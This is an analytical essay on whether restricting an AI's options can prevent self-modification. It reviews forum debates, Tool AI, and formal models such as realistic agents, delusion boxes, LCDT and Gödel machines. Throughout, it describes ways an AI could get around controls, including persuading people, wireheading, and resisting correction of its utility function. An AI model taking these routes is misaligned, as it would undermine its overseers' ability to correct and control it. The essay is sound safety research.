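Qiaochu Yuan gave a version of the objection that doesn't require the AI to run a new program on the machine. The AI could instead write a program and commit to simulating it. Yuan granted that this isn't quite equivalent to self-modification, because it might be slower, but expected it to lead to largely the same problems.

The slowness of simulation gives less protection than it seems to, because simulation multiplies running time by a roughly constant factor and a better method can save far more than that. Suppose the laboratory agent takes 50 steps to simulate one step of a program. Its built-in method has to examine 1,000,000 schedules to find a good one, while the simulated method finds an equally good one after examining 1,000. The simulated method then takes as long as 50,000 examinations by the built-in one, so it is still 20 times faster.

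The defender replied that a person at the computer can always tell a simulated browser from the real one. Others disputed that this is always true, since ordinary users fall for much cruder fakes, such as phishing pages that imitate a bank. But spotting the fake matters only if the danger is that people will be fooled. A simulated program that plans the agent's work doesn't need to fool anyone, because it affects the world through whatever the agent was already allowed to do.

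The defender is right that simulation gives an AI no new permissions. If the laboratory agent can't write to a disk, neither can any program it simulates. But simulation can change how the AI uses the permissions it has, as Yuan argues, and this is what designers fear from a rewrite. Yuan's objection therefore succeeds against any design that lets the AI follow instructions it wrote itself.

### Skills that are programs

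Under the second premise, the AI can improve its database of reasoning methods. Two commenters, ewbrownv and gwern, argued that a capable AI would store its skills as code in a general programming language. The database would then be a collection of programs, and an AI that edited it would be editing the programs it thinks with.

Designers could restrict what an entry may contain. Suppose the laboratory agent may store only the average running time for each kind of job. An engineer can read the whole table, and a bad entry can at worst produce a poor schedule. But the agent can never store a new way of searching for schedules, because a list of averages cannot represent one. If the designers add conditions ("if the queue is long, use method 2") and repetition ("keep swapping jobs until nothing improves"), the agent can store new methods, and with enough memory it can store any program.

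A forum critic of non-self-modifying designs made a stronger objection, arguing that most designs for general AI work by running thinking processes the system developed earlier, so switching off self-modification for safety would amount to a lobotomy. This may be true of the designs the critic had in mind, but it is less obviously true of a system whose fixed algorithm is already good.

The fuller comment on the three-part design recognised the difficulty. It listed what would have to be true for the design to work:

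- The belief database can hold every type of belief from the start, since nobody can update the thinking algorithm to handle new types.
- The thinking algorithm is flexible enough for beliefs to guide it to very high intelligence.
- The same algorithm is rigid enough that no beliefs can make it do something really bad.
- The AI's main goal stays meaningful however its thinking develops.

The flexibility and the rigidity conflict. If a set of beliefs can turn a mediocre planner into a brilliant one, it greatly influences what the planner does, and it is hard to see what would limit that influence to improvements. The defender described permitted changes to the database as "valid", and the proposal needs a test of validity that does much more than check format. How well any such test could work depends on what filters can recognise.

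### Data as code, and read-only hardware

A designer might try to keep an AI from rewriting itself by putting its code on a chip that no program can write to. Joshua Fox pointed out that this would not solve the problem, because data can function as code.

Suppose the laboratory's engineers build a read-only chip that runs an option if its estimated risk is below a limit. The limit is 0.05 and is stored in memory outside the chip. If the agent can change that number to 1, practically every option passes, even though the chip hasn't changed. The engineers can move the limit onto the chip too. But, as with LeCun's hard-wired cost module, the risk estimate still comes from a part that has to learn, so storing a belief that all file operations are harmless has much the same effect as raising the limit.

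Common computer protections don't cover this case. Many processors can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute instructions from it, which stops an attacker from slipping machine code into a text field and running it directly. But a permitted program can still read the text and act on it, as every interpreter for a programming language does. The processor treats the interpreter as code and everything the interpreter reads as data.

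Processors also have privilege levels called rings. The core of the operating system runs in ring zero, and ordinary programs run in an outer ring where they can't touch it. A separate forum proposal would put a "small, stupid, reliable subroutine" in ring zero to stop the AI from changing itself in ways that make it unstable, or from widening its own access. Its proposer said only that ring zero is harder to alter, not that it is impossible. Sceptics asked how anyone could know the subroutine would be small without knowing what was in it.

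The sceptics are right about one of the subroutine's two tasks, which is judging whether a change would make the AI unstable. That requires predicting the AI's behaviour, which no small and stupid program can do. The other task, checking whether a program is trying to write to a protected address, needs very little code, and processors already do it in hardware. Read-only hardware therefore supports the narrow claim well, since it can make the agent's original code physically unalterable, but it adds little support for the broad claim unless the designers also control what that code reads.

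### Goals the AI cannot write to

OrphanWilde's defence was narrower and in some ways better. OrphanWilde proposed making the AI's goals read-only and keeping them in a separate motivational system. The AI could then freely simulate a different set of goals, but doing so wouldn't enable it to act on them, just as a novelist can work out how a burglar would enter a house without wanting to break in.

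In the laboratory, suppose the reasoning component simulates an agent whose only goal is to save electricity. That agent would cancel every job, so the reasoning component passes "cancel every job" to the decision component, with an accurate forecast that 0% of jobs will finish on time. The real utility function scores this option 0 and the night schedule 8.00, so the decision component chooses the night schedule, and the separation works as OrphanWilde wanted.

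OrphanWilde's argument fails if the simulated agent also makes the forecasts. If that agent reports that cancelling every job will lead to 99% of jobs finishing on time, the option scores 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 9.9, and beats the night schedule, even though the goal and the decision rule haven't changed. The argument therefore holds as long as the simulated system supplies ideas and something trustworthy still evaluates them.

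A read-only goal also depends on beliefs for its meaning. According to the fuller comment on the three-part design, the main goal makes sense only given certain beliefs, and those can change. For example, the goal "jobs finish on time" depends on what the agent believes counts as a finished job. If the agent comes to treat a job as finished once a log file contains the word "done", it can satisfy its goal by writing that word in the file.

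*Intelligence modules*, a forum post about an idea of the engineer Eric Drexler, takes the separation further by proposing a module each for motivation, probability estimates, models of the outside world and language understanding. The purpose is to help people understand the AI, for example by reducing each module to a smaller, simpler one they can study. This is a more modest aim than preventing self-modification, but it helps with the false forecasts above, since an engineer who can examine the probability estimator separately might notice that its estimates have started to favour cancelled jobs. In one of the post's scenarios, an opaque AI designs its own successor. The modules there make the successor easier to inspect but don't prevent the AI from being replaced.

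### Three systems in a circle

Tim Tyler pointed out that three systems could improve one another in a circle, with A rewriting B, B rewriting C, and C rewriting A. No system modifies itself, yet after one round all three have changed, and each may be better at improving the next.

This is the clearest counterexample to a ban on changing one's own code. A designer could forbid each system to change the code of any AI, but would then have to define "AI" precisely enough for a filter to apply. A scheduling script that an agent writes for another program is already a borderline case. Access controls are a better response. If engineers make C read-only, C can still rewrite A, and A can still rewrite B, but B can no longer improve C. Since C never gets better at rewriting A, the gains stop compounding. Breaking any one link has this effect, but preventing every change to A requires making A's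 own code read-only. The engineers need to know about every link, including any fourth system that one of the three sets up.

A related objection is that an agent could build a separate system instead of changing itself. If it has good reasons to want a more capable optimizer working for its ends and is able to build one, a ban on altering its own code gives it no reason to refrain. The ban may even strengthen its reasons, because the agent can't get the extra capability by improving itself.

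### Persuading a person

The AI could also get around the restriction by getting someone else to make the change. When the defender argued that web pages can't start new processes, a commenter pointed out that web pages already persuade their users to start them. The defender answered that researchers at the Singularity Institute were not typical users and could learn to tell the AI's output from that of trusted programs or, if necessary, not to look at the AI's output at all.

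The obvious question was why anyone would write a program and never look at its output. In response, the defender distinguished what the AI outputs from what the AI program outputs. The researchers would read the AI's beliefs directly and ignore any messages it composed. A critic replied that an AI that controls its memory controls its beliefs, for example by deleting whatever it doesn't want to believe. The defender agreed that arbitrary deletion would have to be impossible.

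With that condition, the distinction deserves more credit than it has received. Suppose the laboratory agent would gain if engineers believed its decision code was too slow. The engineers read the probability that the code is too slow from the agent's beliefs, where it is currently 50%. The agent can't edit this probability directly, but it can choose which tests to run and when to stop testing. It decides to stop as soon as the probability reaches 90%.

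If the belief component updates correctly on every result, the probability-weighted average of its possible later figures must equal the present 50%. Let q be the chance, by the agent's own estimates, of reaching 90%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.9 × q to the average, so 0.9 × q can't be more than 0.5, and q can't be more than about 56%. If the agent could delete results, it could run noisy tests, throw away every unfavourable one and almost always reach 90%.

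The defender's method limits how far an AI can mislead people through its beliefs, provided that the AI updates honestly and forgets nothing. But it requires giving up everything the AI composes, including plans, explanations and designs. It also doesn't prevent accurate beliefs from leading to changes in the AI. If the decision code really is too slow, the figure will show this, and the engineers may well replace the code. Whether that counts as a failure depends on why the designers wanted to prevent self-modification. Most of them would want an engineer to review a change and make it.

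### Tool AI

The dispute about routing an AI's plans through people had already come up in a more prominent exchange in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute for neglecting the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

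Karnofsky describes agents and tools as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instruction to execute. This restricts the option set much more than the laboratory's filter does, because it leaves only reporting.

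He also answered the objection that advanced AI would have to come from self-improvement and would therefore have to be an agent. He argued that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" in software so far, and that any program capable of the relevant kind of self-improvement would probably already be good enough to serve as a powerful tool. A tool's self-improvement could also stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Karnofsky thus had no objection to changing the AI's code, as long as people decided when the process started and ended.

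One worry was that a tool would need to collect data. He replied that a tool takes its data set as fixed, and if more data would help, it can report what it would collect and why. Over time, people could stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved safe. Each kind they stop reviewing becomes an option that the program can take without asking, so a tool that people come to trust enough becomes an agent with a well-tested option set.

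Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he called the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He argued, among other things, that to find better plans than humanity can, an oracle would have to do original computer science and write its own code. His example was Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. No human brain finds such solutions unaided, so people found them by studying the structure of the problem and writing new programs.

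Yudkowsky noted that people did all of this without modifying themselves, a more careful conclusion than the common one that a powerful AI must be self-modifying. The example shows that a planner needs to write programs and use their results, but not that it must replace its own code. To that extent, it supports the defender in the 2013 thread. It also shows how much a system can achieve while obeying the ban.

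His other main argument was about how the content of the report is chosen. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A person reading one continuation per second would need about 32 years for the first billion. Any usable report therefore leaves out nearly everything, and something has to determine what it includes. If the program picks the report that will give the user the most accurate beliefs, it is choosing an output by its predicted effect on a person.

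Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost and the forecast was accurate. Scoring reports by how good the outcome is for the user can instead favour a false report that leads the user to do something the program rates highly.

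The example doesn't quite refute Karnofsky, because he stipulated that a tool's second step isn't an instruction to maximise anything. One commenter gave his proposal a more definite reading. The program would plan as if for an imaginary user who does whatever it recommends, then report the actions it gave that user. It would never calculate how the real user will react, so it couldn't choose a report for its effect on them. It might still find that the patient's death is the easiest way to end a disease, but it would have to state this plan openly, and the patient could reject it. However, the program would no longer carefully tailor its explanation to the user, who would have to take a very complicated plan on trust.

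Yudkowsky conceded that it might be possible for people to build a smarter-than-human oracle that didn't improve itself, though he thought it unlikely. He agreed that this would remove the problems specific to self-modification, but disputed that it would remove most of the others. He also said that he had made little progress in stating precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion.

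In a tool, a person's review replaces the option filter. The reviewer can catch things that a list of approved actions can't, because a person can ask what a file contains or why a job needs so much memory. But review works only for plans that a person can understand in the time available. Yudkowsky observed that most software acts without human approval. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Where review is slow or expensive, people have an incentive to remove it, and removing it turns the tool into an agent.

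### Which routes need the outside world

The objections describe six general ways around a ban on direct self-modification. Only some of them require the AI to affect anything outside its own memory.

| Route | Acts on the world? | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new program | Yes | No permission to start programs |
| Have other systems make the change | Yes | Code that no other system can change |
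| Persuade a person | Yes, through anything a person reads | Direct readings of beliefs, or refusal by the person |
| Simulate a new program | No | No stored instructions that can direct the AI's choices |
| Store skills as programs | No | A format too simple to express a program |
| Change data that fixed code relies on | No | Read-only storage for that data |

Isolating the machine helps only with the routes in the top half. An AI on a computer with no network connection, no permission to start programs and no readers can still fill its memory with instructions and follow them. While the AI is isolated, its decisions have no effect, so this hardly matters. But by the time someone connects the machine or starts to use its answers, the AI may be following instructions that its designers never tested. The 2013 proposer's plan to make an AI safe before releasing it therefore requires examining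 what the AI has stored as well as its code.

None of the routes in the bottom half gives the AI a permission it lacked, so designers who can't prevent emulation can still keep the AI's permissions so narrow that it would do little harm whatever instructions it followed. This works for a program that proves theorems, but much less well for one that runs a laboratory, whose ordinary work requires it to start programs, write files and send messages to people.

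Leaving the AI a way to rewrite itself also matters only if it has some reason to use it. The commenter Kindly gave a motive in one sentence, and most of the others in the thread assumed one. Everitt and colleagues address the question of motive with theorems about agents that choose their own policy.

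## Mathematical models in which changing oneself is an option

### An action in two parts

In most mathematical models of agents, an agent acts on its environment, percepts come back, and nothing the agent does can alter the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues change this by making every action a pair:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, pₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is the world action, the part that affects the environment, and pₜ₊₁ is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The laboratory agent might pick the pair (schedule the long jobs, policy 7). The jobs join the queue, and policy 7 picks the next pair, which may name a different policy. An agent that doesn't modify itself names its current policy every time.

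The model uses names for policies because actions can't contain the policies themselves. There are always more policies than actions, so some policies have no name. The set of all computer programs is a natural choice of names, with an interpreter that turns each program into the policy it computes. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pick any name at any step. This overstates what a real agent could do, but an agent that behaves well with complete freedom to rewrite itself should also behave well with less freedom.

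In a second version of the model, the action specifies a new utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function. This version is hardly more restrictive than the first, because any ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function. One such function gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would take and 0 otherwise.

In this notation, the option filter limits the list of names to the current policy. The second half of every action then has only one possible value, so the agent is again an ordinary one that cannot change its policy. This is the exact form of the narrow claim, and it holds by construction.

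It holds because only the name determines the next policy, so a world action can change the environment in any way but never alters the policy. In the laboratory, writing new decision code to the shared folder is a world action, and a maintenance program then installs the code. The model has no counterpart to that program, so the file would stay in the folder unused. The model can therefore help work out what an agent would do if it had the option of changing itself, but it can't settle whether removing that option is enough to prevent self-modification.

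Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's beliefs and utility function do not depend on which names it has picked. Designers could prevent self-modification by adding a penalty for it to the utility function, but the penalty would have to apply to every harmful change and not to harmless ones, such as faster code. One aim of Everitt and colleagues was to find out whether an agent could do without such a penalty.

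### Three ways to value a change

Whether an agent changes itself depends on how it values its actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that all add up discounted utility, but differ in which utility function they apply to the future and which policy they expect to follow then. Let Q be the value of an action, V(π) the value of what comes after it if the agent then follows policy π, and E the average over percepts, weighted by the agent's beliefs.

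- A hedonistic agent uses Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]. It scores each step with the utility function it will have after the action.
- An ignorant agent uses Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]. It scores the future with its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will go on acting.
- A realistic agent uses Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]. It also scores the future with its current utility function, but it expects the policy it has just named to do the acting.

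The hedonistic agent has an optimal policy that always changes its utility function. If it installs a function that always returns 1, every step scores 1 and the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ). No step can score more than 1, so no other policy can beat this total. The world actions that go with the change don't affect the score, so an optimal policy can include arbitrarily bad ones.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because it forecasts the future as if its current policy will remain in place. If two policies are identical except that, at one step, they name different policies to follow, the agent predicts the same world actions, percepts and utilities for both. It therefore values them equally, and how it breaks ties decides whether it changes. It could damage itself because the damage doesn't appear in its forecast. According to Everitt and colleagues, agents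 are typically ignorant in this way when their designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent.

The proof for the realistic agent goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far by its original utility function, and consider a new policy that would do worse than the original one after some percept. The agent gives every percept some chance, so naming the new policy has a lower expected value than naming the original. An optimal agent picks the option with the highest expected value, so it won't name the new policy. The same argument applies at every later step. Every policy the agent adopts therefore does as well, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have.

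This theorem still allows the agent to replace its policy with another that does equally well, even if the replacement contains terrible instructions for situations that its own choices rule out. The theorem also gives conditions for Omohundro's claim that AI systems will protect their goals. The agent has to foresee what a change would do and judge the outcome by its current goals.

### The chess agent

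Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its designer wants it to find good moves, but because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

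Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, honest play earns 0.6 a step, and the step on which the agent switches also earns 0.6. After the switch, all moves look equally good to the agent, so it plays carelessly and earns 0.1 a step by the original measure.

| Agent | Value of switching | Value of playing on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 | 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
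| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 ÷ 0.1) = 1.5 | 6 | Plays on |

By the original measure, the hedonistic agent ends up with 1.5, and the ignorant agent gets between 1.5 and 6, depending on how it breaks ties. The tie recurs at every step, so an ignorant agent that tossed a fair coin each time would get only about 1.9 on average.

If the designer fixes the bug, all three agents get 6. This is no change for the realistic agent and an improvement for the other two, so restricting options seems to help. However, the hedonistic agent still values the switch at 10. Suppose it could give up one step's reward to ask a human operator to enter the command, an option the model leaves out. Asking would be worthwhile if the chance of success, q, was above one in six, since 0.9 × (10q + 6(1 − q)) would then exceed 6. The realistic agent would never ask, because it would lose most of its utility if the request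 succeeded. In this sense, Everitt and colleagues regard not wanting to self-modify as more robust than being unable to.

They also prove that for every self-modifying policy, there is a policy that doesn't self-modify, takes the same actions in the world, and has the same realistic value. Being able to rewrite itself therefore doesn't raise the highest value an agent can achieve, so a filter that blocked self-modification wouldn't lower the value a perfect agent achieves.

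In the laboratory, by contrast, the filter lowered the agent's score by 1.05 points. The results differ because the model leaves out the time it takes to compute a policy. The laboratory agent had an imperfect program and could gain from a faster one. The theorems don't cover this reason for self-modification, which is probably the most common one in practice.

### Earlier results and the delusion box

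Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published two of the first mathematical papers on this subject in 2011. In one of them, an agent can replace its own program but can't alter the hardware it runs on, and it picks the program with the highest expected value. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard used a similar set-up to prove that an agent will not choose to modify itself.

An agent following its best policy cannot gain by handing over to a different one. To produce a gain, the different policy would have to choose, after some observation, a better pair of action and next policy than the original would have chosen in the same position. This is impossible because the original, by definition, chooses the best pair in every position.

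Hibbard assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, that the discount factor is constant, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current policy in a tie. Everitt and colleagues point out that, with this last assumption, the result also holds for ignorant agents. They drop the assumption for realistic agents, which can break ties in any way and still act optimally. The result for realistic agents is more useful to designers because it covers every optimal policy, rather than showing only that a well-behaved one exists.

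In the other 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau gave agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its percepts before they reach it. Suppose a reward-seeking agent gets 0.6 a step without using the box, and the box, if it exists, would show it a reward of 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. In Hibbard's account of the argument, trying the box is worth at least P a step, and not trying it is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P). Trying the box is therefore the better choice once P is above about 71%, and the agent can push P close to 1 by exploring.

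Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would all use the box, while an agent seeking knowledge would not consistently use it. Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs.

An agent that uses the box changes neither its policy nor its utility function, so a filter on self-modification would not stop it. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule this out either. Everitt and colleagues concede that their chess agent might alter the chessboard program to send a high reward when it isn't winning. Its utility function would be unchanged, but it would no longer play chess well.

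Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the environment, which it infers from its past actions and observations, instead of from the observations alone. In one of his examples, an agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches a yes-or-no variable in the environment. By watching this variable, it can predict the next value on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it fed itself false observations, it would lose track of the variable and average 0.5, so it keeps watching.

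This is a good reason not to tamper with one's senses, but it doesn't always apply. Hibbard demonstrates it in two small examples, and notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would no longer need to observe it. Designers also have to describe in advance what the utility function refers to and hope that the agent's learned model contains something that fits the description.

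### The price of protecting a goal

A realistic agent judges every future by its current utility function, including futures in which its designers have replaced that function. Suppose the laboratory's engineers notice that the utility function leaves out electricity costs and plan to install a corrected version tomorrow. The agent expects 0.80 points a day by its current function if the engineers don't change it, which is worth 8.00. If the corrected agent would finish only 70% of jobs on time, the correction is worth 0.80 + 0.9 × 7.00, or 7.10. The agent would give up anything less than 0.90 points to stop the correction. The filter doesn't remove this incentive, and it still allows the agent to email the engineers and ask them to wait.

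Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agent will resist attempts by others to change its utility function, but they do not prove it, because only the agent can change that function in their model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify the people or processes that stand between it and its goal. The paper relies partly on later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, who used diagrams of causes and decisions to work out when an agent gains by tampering with its reward process. But they also identified designs that remove the incentive, so the conclusion depends on the agent's design.

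If designers intend the realistic agent's utility function to change as it learns what people want, the agent will judge that process by its present function and may also modify itself to stop learning. It may stop exploring for a similar reason. Suppose the laboratory agent has a built-in rule that makes it try a random schedule 5% of the time, and it believes random schedules finish only 40% of jobs on time. With the rule, it expects 0.78 a day, worth 7.8. Without the rule, it expects a schedule worth 8.0. By its own estimates it should delete the rule, even though random trials might be its only way to discover that its beliefs about some machine are wrong.

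In this case, restricting the agent's options can preserve the exploration rule, which a realistic value function can't do. If the agent has no option to delete the rule, it keeps exploring even when it estimates that another action is better. A filter on options can therefore protect a feature that the designers want but the agent's utility function doesn't reward, at least from direct deletion.

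### Ignoring one's effect on other decisions

Another approach is to keep the agent from taking its influence on people into account. The forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* starts from causal decision theory, which says to choose the action with the best causal consequences. An LCDT agent ("lonely" causal decision theory) does the same, but first cuts the last link in every causal chain from its present decision to another decision, whether a person's, another program's or its own at a later time. It then treats those decisions as independent of what it does now. This is meant to prevent deception, since an agent that sees no way to affect anyone's decisions has no reason to mislead anyone.

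The post tests the rule on small problems in which the agent can replace its own algorithm before it acts. In two of them, the agent has to copy a person's choice or take an action that a person approves of. An ordinary causal agent is indifferent to replacing its algorithm in these problems, because its current one will already choose the best action. In another problem, the agent has to imitate HCH, a hypothetical arrangement in which simulated humans consult other simulated humans. Here, self-modification can also alter the agent's internal model of those humans. The ordinary agent uses this option, for example by making the simulated humans always choose the same thing so that they are easy to imitate. The LCDT agent expects no benefit from self-modification because it has cut the links that lead out of that decision.

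That makes the LCDT agent indifferent, and the post assumes that an indifferent agent will do nothing, because that takes the least effort. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it resembles an ignorant agent, since it believes that its later decisions won't depend on whether it modifies itself, and it is open to the same kind of accident. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggested that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space. Suppose the laboratory agent worked this way, and the space taken up by its decision code would let 81% of jobs finish on time instead of 80%. It would value deleting the code at 8.1 and leaving it alone at 8.0, because it assumes that its future decisions will be made as usual either way.

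A defender of the rule replied that it was meant only to produce an agent that doesn't deceive, not one with good goals. If the agent is going to delete itself, the defender argued, it will do so in training, where its designers can see the problem and correct it. This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that show up in training, but a weaker one for situations that arise only after deployment.

An LCDT agent sees nothing to gain from indirect routes such as emailing a technician to ask for new code, because it believes it can't influence the technician's decision. For the same reason, it can't usefully ask someone to open a door. The protection depends on the agent's causal model marking people as decision-makers. If the model represents the technician as a collection of mechanisms, none of which is an agent, the causal links stay in place and persuasion looks useful again. A variant that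 cuts links only after they have passed through one decision modifies itself in every test that allows self-modification, except the plain imitation test.

### Agents that fall slightly short of perfect

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this in the same model. Their ε-optimizer is an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available. If it can modify itself, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

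ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), at which point the agent earns nothing.

The formula follows from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent looks ahead from the first step. The agent can overlook anything that counts for less than ε, so a distant loss can be enormous and still escape it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, or 1% of the maximum total of 10, the possible loss grows like this:

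| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10.00 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. Each of its policies specifies the next one to take control. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Seen from the first step, everything lost after step 44 is worth about 0.097, which is below the 0.1 the agent is allowed to lose. A higher discount factor delays the decline. At 0.99, with the same ε, the guarantee becomes empty only after nearly 690 steps.

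The contrasting case is an agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge. If its utility function is off by at most ε a step, it can lose up to 2ε ÷ (1 − γ), which is 0.2 for an ε of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Wrong beliefs can lead to larger losses. If the agent's probabilities for the next percept are off by at most one percentage point, the bound is about 1.65. Neither bound grows with time, and both are the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. Even when its beliefs are wrong, an agent that optimizes perfectly keeps doing what is best according to those beliefs, so it never adopts a policy that it considers worse.

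A perfect realistic agent does not need its options restricted, but real agents are imperfect. Tětek and colleagues find that a fixed agent keeps its loss within ε while a self-modifying one may not, which is probably the best mathematical argument for restricting options.

The comparison depends on the standard the fixed agent must meet. A fixed policy of acting well for 44 steps and badly ever after would also pass the same test on the first step. The fixed agent stays within ε only if it meets the standard afresh at every step. It is reasonable to expect this of an agent that chooses anew each time. The danger in self-modification comes from handing control to a policy that is not held to the standard. If all its later policies met the standard, a self-modifying agent would be just as safe as the fixed one.

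The bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents decline this fast. Their agent can adopt any policy at any time, and nobody can correct it along the way. The decline matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. The researchers expect this difference to be common, because designers often introduce discounting to make the calculation manageable, not because they care less about next year.

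Setting ε to zero recovers the theorem about realistic agents. Tětek and colleagues say that it then holds only with probability 1, rather than in every case as in the original. Both papers assume that every percept has a positive probability, so this difference shouldn't matter over any finite number of steps.

They are cautious about applying any of this to agents that are part of their environment. Such an agent may eventually turn a limited ability to modify itself into an almost unlimited one.

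### Edits that spoil learning

Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn, even when every change looks like an improvement. Suppose the laboratory agent sorts jobs into quick and slow by their size. It starts with one cutoff and calls any job above it slow. If its records contain a small job that was slow and a larger one that was quick, a single cutoff can't fit both. So the agent adds a second cutoff, above which the label flips back to quick, and later a third. Each addition lets it fit the records at least as well as before. With enough cutoffs, the agent can fit any records, including pure noise, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will sort new jobs correctly.

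The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a single cutoff and rises by one with each cutoff the agent adds. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a learner which rewrites its own family of rules remains learnable if and only if a single finite limit holds for the VC dimension of every family its edits can reach. "Learnable" has its standard meaning here, that with enough examples the learner will predict nearly as well as its best rule, whatever process produced the data. The paper also shows that an agent which gets extra utility for flexibility can keep approving edits that add flexibility forever without fitting its evidence any worse.

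The condition concerns what the edits can produce, so designers could meet it without banning edits. They could let the laboratory agent rewrite its sorting rule any number of times, as long as the rule never has more than 20 cutoffs. An agent that exceeds the limit loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still predict well on the jobs it actually receives.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, applies this result to correction by people. If an agent can expand its own capacity without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalize to new cases. If an engineer points out ten wrongly sorted jobs, for example, the agent might add exceptions for those ten and sort the eleventh as badly as before. Unlike the realistic agent, which resists correction, this agent has changed itself so that the correction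 no longer has much effect.

### Any rewrite, given a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the opposite of an agent with a restricted option set. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that approves rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a program for acting in its environment and a program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what is known about the environment, and its utility function. The search program generates candidate rewrites of the machine's software and tries to prove that making a given rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite.

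The machine adopts the first rewrite that it can prove is better than continuing to search. The value of continuing to search includes every better rewrite that the search might find, so the proof already takes those later rewrites into account. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent.

A proof need not involve an exact forecast. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install, without knowing how much utility the machine will gain in its lifetime. The machine has to ignore some useful rewrites, either because its axioms are too weak to prove their value or because finding a proof would take too long. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, human programmers can't do much either. They can't produce a proof, but they routinely adopt changes on the evidence of tests.

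The proof ensures safety only to the extent that the axioms are accurate and the utility function accounts for harm. Axioms can be consistent and still describe the environment wrongly, and the machine proves only that a rewrite is useful, which doesn't make it harmless. Suppose the laboratory's engineers limit the agent's search for new scheduling programs to 100 rounds because they have shown that a search of that length can't produce a dangerous program. If more rounds would get more jobs done on time, and the utility function counts only jobs, the machine could prove that it should remove the limit, and the engineers' reasoning would then no longer apply to the agent.

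Like the realistic agent, the machine can change its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that receives its axioms and utility function as read-only data, which is closer to OrphanWilde's proposal for goals that the AI can't write to. Researchers have since built programs that replace the proof with performance tests.

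Some recent theory also models agents more like those in use. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent consists of a fixed model M and a changeable part Cₖ, the harness of surrounding software. The agent does its users' tasks and is also given the task of writing modifications based on its past failures. Each modification it adopts changes the agent that will write the next one. The basic version of the theory assumes that the users' tasks don't depend on the agent. The laboratory agent would break this assumption if it emailed staff to ask for shorter jobs.

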